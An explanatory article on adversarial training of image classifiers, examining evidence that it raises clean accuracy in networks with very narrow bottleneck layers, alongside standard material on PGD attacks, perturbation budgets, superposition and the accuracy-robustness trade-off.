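# When adversarial training raises clean accuracy in networks that are too small

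## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and narrow networks

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. Engineers fit the network's weights to labelled examples by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. Standard training uses unmodified examples. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters each example, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss, and engineers train the network on the altered version. This usually makes the network much harder to fool but somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. It is far less certain that a narrow network can do better on ordinary pictures after adversarial training than after standard training. No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of training on ordinary pictures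 across a range of widths.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, about one step in an 8-bit image file. They attributed this weakness to the way networks sum their inputs. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. An attacker who moves every input by ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, shifts the total by ε × n × the average size of a weight. The total shift grows with n although no input changes by more than ε, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

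The limit on the alteration is the perturbation budget, written ε. It means little without a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, define the permitted set as a ball around the input x:

$$\mathbb{B}_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The subscript p specifies the norm. Under ℓ∞, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and under ℓ2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) also allows p = 0, which counts the altered numbers, and p = 1, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

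Most experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, use ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 is less than a fiftieth of that, so results at the same ε in different norms are not directly comparable.

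### Projected gradient descent

To find a damaging change inside the ball, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. The attack starts from a random point in the ball. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives for every colour value the direction that raises the loss. It moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. Then it projects: any value that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

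$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\right)$$

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and Π the projection.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection cuts it back to 108, where it stays. Seven steps can move a value 14 units, so even one with a bad start can cross most of the 16-unit range. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The ℓ2 version of the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length,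 and the projection shrinks the whole change when its length exceeds the budget.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is a relative of PGD that takes a single step of size ε from the original image. It takes little computation, but networks can overfit to it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no real resistance to PGD.

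PGD is a local search, so it isn't guaranteed to find the worst change in the ball, but experiments suggest it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Measured accuracy under attack still depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

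### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the ordinary fitting of the weights. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights as usual to reduce the average loss over the data. For each batch of images, the engineer runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images, and then discards those images because the attacks must be recomputed for the updated network. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to each update.

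Since S includes the zero perturbation, the inner maximum is never smaller than the loss on the unaltered picture. A network that could bring the attacked loss close to zero would therefore fit the unaltered training pictures too. If the network cannot do that, training may worsen its fit to an unaltered picture to reduce the loss at another point in the ball, because the objective has no separate term for the unaltered picture.

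Earlier adversarial training did include such a term. According to Bai and colleagues, the first experiments trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked examples, and a min-max formulation with attacked examples only appeared in 2015. The objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used belongs to the older kind:

$$\lambda\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y)$$

They set λ to 0.5 throughout. The formula reduces to standard training at λ = 1 and loses its clean term at λ = 0. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a third family alongside the min-max form. This family keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked picture. A gain in accuracy on ordinary pictures is a much weaker result when it comes from a half-and-half mixture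 with a weak attack than when it comes from PGD examples alone, where the network never trains on an ordinary picture.

### Accuracy, fit and the usual price

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it should be reported with the name of the attack because it varies between attacks. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a single CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Recent work tends to report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of gradient-based attacks plus one that uses random search. The clean-accuracy gain, which is usually negative, is clean accuracy after adversarial training minus clean accuracy after standard training, for the same architecture and data.

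The test pictures are ones the network did not train on, and the train-test gap is the difference between clean accuracy on the training set and on the test set. A network overfits when it does well on its training pictures, partly by memorising their incidental details, and noticeably worse on new ones. It underfits when it does badly even on the training pictures. A regulariser is anything in training that restrains the fit to shrink the gap, such as a penalty on large weights. Too much regularisation turns overfitting into underfitting. When Goodfellow and colleagues put such a penalty on the first layer of an MNIST network, with a seemingly tiny coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck at more than 5% error on its training set.

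*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports CIFAR-10 figures that show the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with robustness. Three of the four test figures match those Mądry and colleagues had published for their wide network two years earlier.

| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, test set | 95.2% | 87.3% |
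| Clean accuracy, training set | 100% | 100% |
| Train-test gap (by subtraction) | 4.8 points | 12.7 points |
| Robust accuracy, test set | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from almost zero to nearly half but lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Both networks fitted their training images perfectly, so underfitting cannot explain the drop, which comes entirely from a wider gap between training and test accuracy. A regulariser is meant to narrow that gap, and there are competing theories about why adversarial training widened it. The size of the drop also depends on the data. On MNIST, the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

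Plain PGD training still lowers clean accuracy by about as much. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained two common CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and averaged three runs of each. ResNet-18 reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, while the much wider WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49% and 50.96%. The wide network's clean accuracy is nearly eight points below the 95.2% from 2017, but the comparison is rough because the 2017 figure comes from a similar wide network trained with a different recipe. Their refinement of the method changed the wide network's clean accuracy by 0.05 points. Zhao and colleagues tabulate a dozen or so methods for ResNet-18, with clean accuracies between about 80% and 84%, and note that the loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget.

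### Two kinds of under-capacity

All the networks in that comparison are large for their task. An under-capacity model is too small to fit its training data well, however long it trains, and people use the term for two rather different designs.

Mądry and colleagues began one series of MNIST experiments with a network that was small throughout. It had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture), followed by a layer of 64 units. They then repeatedly doubled the size of every layer. At the small end of the series, PGD training with a budget of 0.3 led to a network that gave every digit the same label, although standard training of the same design produced an accurate classifier. A network may therefore have enough capacity to classify clean digits but too little to classify attacked ones.

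The other design is a large network with one narrow layer, a bottleneck, through which all information for the prediction must pass. Stevinson and colleagues built such networks from a vision transformer, an architecture that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. Their transformer had 12 layers, 384 numbers per patch and roughly 21 million weights, and they put a layer of m units just before the final classification step. Under standard training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 58.7% with two units, 79.0% with three, 87.4% with five and 89.3% with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, narrowing the layer from 100 units to 20 lowered clean accuracy by only about four points, from 70.2% to 66.3%. When they repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, clean accuracy fell less at small widths than it had with the transformer.

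The 58.7% test accuracy alone doesn't establish whether the network underfits. Two units are in principle enough to separate ten classes without error, because the classes can be placed at different angles around a circle and the final layer can tell them apart by angle. The 21 million weights before the bottleneck may be able to memorise the right position for each of the 50,000 training images. The network could then reach high training accuracy but fail on new images, and so overfit despite the bottleneck. If training never finds such an arrangement, the network underfits. Training accuracy is needed to distinguish these cases and to determine whether there is overfitting for a regulariser to reduce.

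A narrow layer also changes how a network stores information. A feature is a property of the input, "has wheels" for instance, which the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Superposition is the storing of more features than the layer has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Reading out feature j then gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

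where h is the layer's activation, $a_j$ the strength of feature j and $v_j$ its direction (taken to have length one). The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted effect of other features on this one. It stays small on natural pictures, where few features are active at once, and an attacker can make it large. Some features are also fragile in themselves. A non-robust feature is an input pattern that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

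### Why a gain would be surprising

Adversarial training sometimes acts as a regulariser. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the test error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84% by training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples. But a regulariser helps by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy, and a network that underfits has little gap to narrow. More regularisation should lower its accuracy on both the training and test images.

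Goodfellow and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, from a case simple enough to solve exactly. In logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights w and an offset b, the worst ℓ∞ attack has a closed form, and the loss on an attacked example with label y = ±1 becomes

$$\zeta\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^\top x+b)\right),\qquad \zeta(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

The term y(wᵀx + b) is the margin, the amount by which the model gets the example right. The attack reduces it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This barely affects a model that can make its margins large, since ζ is then close to zero. A model that cannot is penalized on every example throughout training. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" therefore concludes that "in the underfitting regime, adversarial training will simply worsen underfitting." The small MNIST networks that collapsed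 under PGD are an extreme example. This argument does not explain why a network that is already too small would do better on clean images after adversarial training.

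## What has been measured in small and bottlenecked networks

Only one group, Second Look Research, appears to have trained the same bottlenecked network with and without adversarial training and reported its clean accuracy at each width. Its results are in *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, an undated documentation page for 80 sets of network weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The group repeats published experiments, and this work began as a replication of the bottleneck study by Stevinson and colleagues. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy by a large margin at the two narrowest widths and lowered it, as usual, at the two widest. No paper, workshop report or forum post appears to have followed up the finding, and the group asks readers to treat it as "an observation from these runs, not an established result."

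### Adversarial training at four bottleneck widths

Second Look Research trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, using the bottleneck design of Stevinson and colleagues. At each of four widths, it trained five networks on unmodified images and five on PGD examples. The attack took seven steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget used in most CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives the mean clean test accuracy and the standard deviation across the five random seeds.

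| Bottleneck width m | Standard training | Adversarial training | Clean-accuracy gain (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.00 ± 3.37% | 78.39 ± 0.56% | +24.39 points |
| 3 | 78.26 ± 0.58% | 85.56 ± 0.61% | +7.30 points |
| 5 | 87.10 ± 0.74% | 85.34 ± 0.40% | −1.76 points |
| 10 | 89.91 ± 0.79% | 85.27 ± 0.46% | −4.64 points |

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy changes from a gain to a loss somewhere between three and five units. The gains at two and three units are far larger than the spread between seeds, so an unlucky seed is not a plausible explanation.

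The gain arises because standard training does very badly at small widths. Clean accuracy after adversarial training stays at around 85.4% between ten units and three, then drops by seven points at two units. Over the same range, clean accuracy after standard training drops by 36 points. No adversarially trained network matched the 89.91% that standard training reached with ten units, so the gain matters only when the layer has to stay narrow. An engineer who can widen it would do better to widen it and use standard training.

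The replication's standard-training baselines agree fairly well with those in the original study by Stevinson and colleagues. They are within a point at three, five and ten units, but lower at two units, 54.0% against 58.7%. Even against the higher figure, the adversarially trained networks would still be about 20 points ahead. This agreement does not rule out a weakness in both sets of baselines that could produce such a gain, since the replication deliberately follows the original's design.

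A budget of 2/255 is small, but attacks of that size can greatly reduce these networks' accuracy. When Stevinson and colleagues attacked their own standard-trained transformers with it, accuracy in the runs they tested fell from 57.6% to 11.5% at two units and from 89.1% to 13.8% at ten. A network that resists such attacks must differ a good deal from a standard-trained one. Second Look Research lists no robust accuracy for its adversarially trained networks, so it is unclear how much resistance they gained. If they gained little, the altered images may have worked mainly as data augmentation, which means training on varied copies of each picture.

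Training accuracy is also missing, and it matters more for explaining the gain. Second Look Research suggests that the two-unit network is "capacity-starved and underfits" under standard training and that adversarial training "appears to act as a regulariser there." These two claims are hard to reconcile because regularisers mainly correct overfitting, and a test accuracy of 54% doesn't establish that this network underfits. The group released each network's validation loss and accuracy for all 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Those records could show whether the two-unit networks were still improving when training ended, but not how well the networks fitted their training images.

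The experiment also covers only one budget, one dataset and one type of network. The group's networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all had standard training. Adversarial training would have been less likely to raise clean accuracy in these networks, because narrowing the layer hurt them much less. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 67.52% with 100 units to 65.11% with 20. On Tiny-ImageNet it fell from 55.18% with 200 units to 54.44% with 40. In both cases the narrowest layer had one unit for every five classes, the same ratio as two units for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so this ratio doesn't predict the collapse in clean accuracy. The collapse seems to require a layer that is very narrow in absolute terms, together with something else about the network or the data.

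### What a two-unit layer costs under standard training

Stevinson and colleagues provide the best evidence on what that something else might be, because they put the same bottleneck behind three backbones. A backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into features before the final layers classify it. Besides the transformer, they used ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches as a transformer does but combines them with fully connected layers. All figures below are clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 after standard training, each averaged over five seeds.

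| Backbone | m = 10 | m = 5 | m = 3 | m = 2 | Loss from m = 10 to m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 89.3% | 87.4% | 79.0% | 58.7% | 30.6 points |
| MLP-Mixer | 91.5% | 90.9% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 8.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 2.7 points |

The two-unit layer is the same in all three rows, but the accuracy lost by adding it varies more than tenfold. Two units can be enough because ten class directions fit around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The final layer scores each class by how far the activation reaches along that class's direction. If an activation points exactly along one class's direction, that class scores highest, because the two neighbouring classes get only cos 36° ≈ 0.81 times its score and the rest get less. The ResNet-50 result confirms that this works in practice, since the network classified 94.5% of test images correctly with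 a two-unit layer.

The width of the layer alone therefore can't explain the transformer's loss of 30.6 points. Part of the cause must be the features that the backbone passes to the bottleneck, or the way training shapes the two together. In a further experiment that supports this, Stevinson and colleagues took a larger transformer pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and applied the same bottleneck procedure. Its accuracy was close to 100%, so transformers can evidently distinguish ten classes through a bottleneck when they start from good enough features.

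The accuracy lost by narrowing the bottleneck also depends on the dataset. STL-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but only 5,000 labelled training images against CIFAR-10's 50,000. Stevinson and colleagues used the ResNet-50 for STL-10 because there was too little data to train a transformer from scratch. The network reached 89.0% with ten units and 67.1% with two, a loss of 21.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the same backbone with a two-unit layer lost only 2.7 points.

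Comparing STL-10 with CIFAR-10 does not cleanly test whether a narrow layer does most harm when data are scarce, as an explanation based on overfitting would suggest. The datasets also differ in image size and in how many weight updates the networks received. The study held back a tenth of the training images for validation and used batches of 128, which gives about 35 updates per epoch on STL-10 and about 350 on CIFAR-10. Both had the same limit of 300 epochs, so the STL-10 networks may have had too little training to find a good arrangement of classes on the circle.

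Stevinson and colleagues did not train any of these networks adversarially, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work. Their figures are therefore not evidence for or against a gain in clean accuracy, but they do indicate how large a gain could be.

A rough calculation shows how much the backbone could matter. Suppose that adversarial training lowered every backbone's accuracy by the 4.6 points that the replicated transformer lost at ten units, but also removed the whole penalty for narrowing the layer. At two units, the MLP-Mixer would then reach 86.9%, about four points above standard training, and the ResNet-50 would reach 92.6%, about two points below it. These assumptions are generous to adversarial training, because the adversarially trained transformers still lost 6.9 points between ten units and two. If the MLP-Mixer lost as much, it would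 reach 80.0%, below the 82.7% it gets from standard training. Neither backbone could gain anything close to 24 points, because neither loses nearly that much from narrowing under standard training. If the calculation is even roughly right, the effect that Second Look Research found is limited to networks that standard training handles badly at small widths and does not extend to narrow networks in general.

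### Networks that are small throughout

Networks with few units in every layer are a different case from the bottlenecked transformer, and there the evidence runs mostly against a gain.

In the clearest example, a small MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD collapsed to predicting a single label. Such a network classifies at most about 11% of the test digits correctly, because ones are slightly more common than other digits. Standard training produced an accurate classifier, so PGD training greatly reduced clean accuracy.

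The loss function helps explain this collapse. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on every picture. No attack can raise this loss, because the output does not depend on the picture. If the best digit classifier a small network can represent has a loss above 2.30 under attack, the network lowers its training loss by ignoring the picture. The same thing happens if a better solution exists but training can't find it.

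The collapse does not directly contradict the result for the bottlenecked transformer, because the two experiments differ in at least two ways. The MNIST budget of 0.3 was about 38 times the transformer's budget of 2/255, although nearly black-and-white digits tolerate much larger changes than photographs do. The MNIST network also had too few filters in its early layers, where it had to learn its defence, whereas the transformer had 12 full-sized layers before its bottleneck in which to do so. Either difference could turn a gain into a loss, and no published experiment separates their effects.

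Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a wider version on CIFAR-10. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, reproduced their plots and summarised them as showing that more capacity improves both accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy even in the wide version, as it usually does.

Borji tested 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to a million weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in the format of MNIST). He trained each design five times and averaged its clean accuracy with its accuracy under FGSM and under 20 steps of PGD. The average rose roughly in line with the number of weights and then levelled off. To check whether larger networks were robust only because they were more accurate, he divided the results by each network's clean accuracy. The relationship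 weakened but remained. He used only standard training, so the results don't show whether adversarial training would have raised the clean accuracy of the smallest designs.

The evidence from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is more direct. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that adversarial training with single-step attacks lowered clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. The deeper of two models lost less clean accuracy than the smaller one and became more robust. Making the model slightly larger recovered part of the loss. If adversarial training especially helped models short of capacity, the smaller model should have lost less clean accuracy. The attacks were weak and neither model had a bottleneck, so the result is stronger evidence against a general advantage for small networks than against the gain at two and three units.

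*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* contrasts this loss with earlier reports of higher test accuracy after adversarial training, including Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST result, and suggests regularisation as a possible reason. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) also reported a gain. On MNIST, its fully connected networks generalised better when trained only on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the effect on fully connected networks resembled that of dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. For convolutional networks, the effect depended heavily on image preprocessing.

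These experiments show that clean accuracy can rise in modest networks on small datasets, but they do not vary network width. The 2015 paper argues that random noise pushes the boundary between classes away from each training picture in every direction, so a model with limited capacity may waste some of it on directions that were already safe. An adversarial change pushes the boundary only where it is closest. This is a reason to prefer adversarial examples to noise in a small model, but not a reason to prefer them to clean pictures, which make no such demand on capacity.

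Much of the remaining work on network size is about robust accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that robust accuracy on ImageNet kept rising with depth up to ResNet-638, while standard training gains little beyond about 152 layers. The collapsed MNIST network showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale, so one would expect small networks to lose more from adversarial training.

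Comparisons of robust accuracy across widths also need care, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one 16 times as wide as the other, under an ℓ2 PGD attack with a budget of 1.0. The wider network's robust accuracy was 10.14 points higher. The lead shrank to 0.41 points once the attack compensated for losses too close to zero to provide a usable gradient and for points where the network's gradient is not well defined.

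Clean accuracy is measured on unattacked pictures, so a failing attack can't distort it at test time. But the same failures could weaken the attack during training. An experiment that reports a clean-accuracy gain therefore also needs to report robust accuracy under a reliable attack. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the network did well on clean pictures despite facing strong attacks in training or because it rarely faced any.

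### Narrow networks in research on superposition

Since 2025, several groups have trained narrow networks adversarially to find out whether this changes how many features a network stores. They mostly report feature counts.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) cover the widest range of sizes in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used PGD to train fully connected networks with 8 to 512 hidden units, convolutional networks with 8 to 64 filters, and versions of ResNet-18 from a quarter of the normal width to double. They also trained each design with a perturbation budget of zero, which is standard training, so they had the matched pairs of networks needed to compare clean accuracy by width. However, they published the effective number of features in each layer, not that comparison. They estimated this number with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's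 activations down into components, only a few of which are active at a time.

Among the single-layer MNIST networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features in those with 8 hidden units and increased it in those with 512. Harder tasks shifted the effect towards reduction, and on problems with ten classes the count fell by as much as 60%. Bereska and colleagues call the reduction pattern scarcity and the increase pattern abundance. A two-unit bottleneck with ten classes seems to fall well within the scarcity pattern, but the feature counts can't establish whether losing features there helps or harms clean accuracy.

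In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. After training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the networks stored fewer features per unit. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition adds to a network's capacity, so reducing it also reduces capacity, which would explain why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. By the same reasoning, a narrow layer should lose the most because it depends most on superposition.

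Second Look Research found the opposite, at least for the transformer. This may be because the tasks differ. The toy network has to reconstruct every feature, and all count equally towards its loss, so dropping any feature makes its output worse. A classifier only has to choose among ten labels, so it can drop a feature that adds little to that choice without losing much accuracy. It may even benefit if the feature was interfering with more useful ones.

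*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses toy models and a synthetic dataset in which the experimenters chose in advance which features were robust. Adversarially trained models stored fewer features than standard-trained ones across the range of sparsity tested, and the features they dropped were the non-robust ones. In ordinary photographs, non-robust features help to predict the label, so dropping them should normally reduce clean accuracy. Adversarial training would raise a bottlenecked classifier's clean accuracy only if the benefit of reduced interference outweighed the loss of useful information, and these experiments do not test whether that happens.

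## Why standard training should win on clean accuracy, and three ways it can lose

Standard training should do at least as well as adversarial training on ordinary pictures, because it searches for the weights with the lowest error on those pictures, while adversarial training searches for something else. This argument depends on three conditions that real training never fully meets. Second Look Research found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy at two and three units, and any genuine gain of this kind must come from the failure of at least one condition.

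### The optimality argument

Each setting of a network's weights gives one classifier. Call the set of all classifiers that an architecture can produce its class, F. The clean error R(f) of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels an unaltered picture, which is one minus its clean accuracy. Learning theorists call the lowest error within a class the best-in-class error, a term that also appears in *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026), a paper on loss functions:

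$$R^*_{\mathcal F}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)$$

Now assume that the training data are unlimited, that the loss is simply the error rate, and that training finds the exact minimum. Standard training then returns a classifier whose clean error equals the best-in-class error. Adversarial training of the same architecture also returns a member of F, and no member has a lower error than that. Hence

$$R(f_{\text{adv}})\;\ge\;R^*_{\mathcal F}=R(f_{\text{std}})$$

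and the clean-accuracy gain is zero at best. The size of F plays no part in this. A two-unit bottleneck shrinks the class and may raise the best-in-class error, but standard training would still reach that error. Low capacity alone can't produce a gain.

The same conclusion follows from what adversarial training minimises. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the clean error and a boundary error, which is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right but that an attack within the budget can make it mislabel. Adversarial training minimises the sum, so it favours a classifier with a higher clean error whenever the boundary error falls by more than the clean error rises.

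In the CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. In exchange, it lowered boundary error (error under attack minus clean error) by about 50 points, from 91.7% to 41.5%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a case of the inequality for a transformer that reads labelled examples and then classifies a new one. With unlimited data and training that reaches the exact minimum, the model trained without an attack has the lowest possible clean error. A model trained with any positive attack budget has a clean error that is higher by a fixed amount, except in one special case where the two are equal.

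### Three conditions that fail in practice

Training sets are limited, and many classifiers that agree on every training picture disagree on new ones. Training on altered pictures may produce a classifier that does better on new pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) built a problem where this happens, with a flat true function and noisy labels. Adversarial training gave a lower test error than standard training because it made the fit less sensitive to the noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues also saw gains on small training sets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), mainly on MNIST, but the gains faded as they added data.

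Standard training also minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, because the error on one picture is either 0 or 1 and gives no gradient to follow. If the class contains every possible classifier, minimising a suitable substitute also minimises the error rate. This guarantee can fail in a restricted class, so limited capacity matters once the loss differs from the error rate. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that, among linear classifiers, the minimiser of a convex substitute can be almost arbitrarily wrong even when the class includes the best possible classifier.

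Training may also stop short of the minimum, because it follows gradients over an uneven loss surface for a fixed number of epochs and can end at poor weights when much better ones exist. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting constant pixels between the rows and columns of each image raised the clean accuracy of a standard-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.47% to 95.63%. The paper attributes the gain to easier optimisation, but the larger images also give the convolutional layers more positions to process, so this explanation is uncertain.

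When one of these conditions fails, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, but it doesn't always. Nearly every network in the adversarial training literature violates all three, and most still lose clean accuracy.

In the bottlenecked transformer, at least one condition must have failed badly. Standard training ended at 54% clean accuracy, even though adversarial training produced weights for the same two-unit architecture that reach about 78%.

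### Splitting a gain into two parts

Test error equals training error plus the train-test gap. The same holds for the changes in these quantities when an engineer replaces standard training with adversarial training:

$$\Delta E_{\text{test}}=\Delta E_{\text{train}}+\Delta(E_{\text{test}}-E_{\text{train}})$$

Both errors are measured on unaltered pictures, even for the adversarially trained network. Each Δ is the value after adversarial training minus the value after standard training, so a clean-accuracy gain of 3 points means a ΔE_test of −3. The invented numbers below are for two networks with the same gain.

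| Invented example | Training error | Train-test gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting network, standard training | 4% | 16 points | 20% |
| Overfitting network, adversarial training | 6% | 11 points | 17% |
| Underfitting network, standard training | 18% | 2 points | 20% |
| Underfitting network, adversarial training | 15% | 2 points | 17% |

In the overfitting network, adversarial training lowers training accuracy by 2 points but narrows the gap between training and test accuracy by 5. In the underfitting network, the gap stays the same, and the whole gain comes from a better fit to the training images.

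The two parts also correspond to different failed conditions. If standard training had found the lowest possible error rate on its training pictures, no other method could fit them better. So if adversarial training lowers the training error, either standard training's optimisation stopped short or minimising the substitute loss did not minimise the error rate. Adversarial training can narrow the gap between training and test error only when data is limited, because with unlimited data the two errors are equal.

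At two units, test error fell from 46.00% with standard training to 21.61% with adversarial training. By the identity, if the whole gain came from a narrower gap between training and test error, standard training must have fitted the training images at least as well as adversarial training. A network's training error is normally no higher than its test error, so the standard-trained networks would need a training accuracy of at least 78.39%. If their training accuracy were only 60%, a better fit to the training images would account for at least 18 of the 24 points. The weights are public, so anyone could measure their training accuracy by running the networks on the unaltered training images.

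### Data in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Researchers have three main explanations for the usual loss of clean accuracy, and they have different implications for small models. According to Tsipras and colleagues, the data themselves can force the loss. They demonstrate this with an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the inputs are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

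With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the input x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other inputs is only slightly better than chance, but the mean of their average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak input from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then usually gives the wrong label, while x₁, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes.

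This limit applies to every classifier, however complex. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier must correctly label at least four in five of the cases where x₁ is wrong, which it can only do by relying on the weak inputs instead of x₁. After the attack, an ordinary case where x₁ is right looks exactly like a clean case of the opposite label where x₁ is wrong. The classifier therefore mislabels at least four in five of these attacked cases. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19% when clean accuracy is 99%.

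For slightly larger η, they also prove that a linear classifier trained on unlimited attacked data relies on x₁ and gets 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Standard training gets more than 99% on clean inputs but less than 1% under attack. Because the result assumes unlimited data, more data can't close the gap in clean accuracy.

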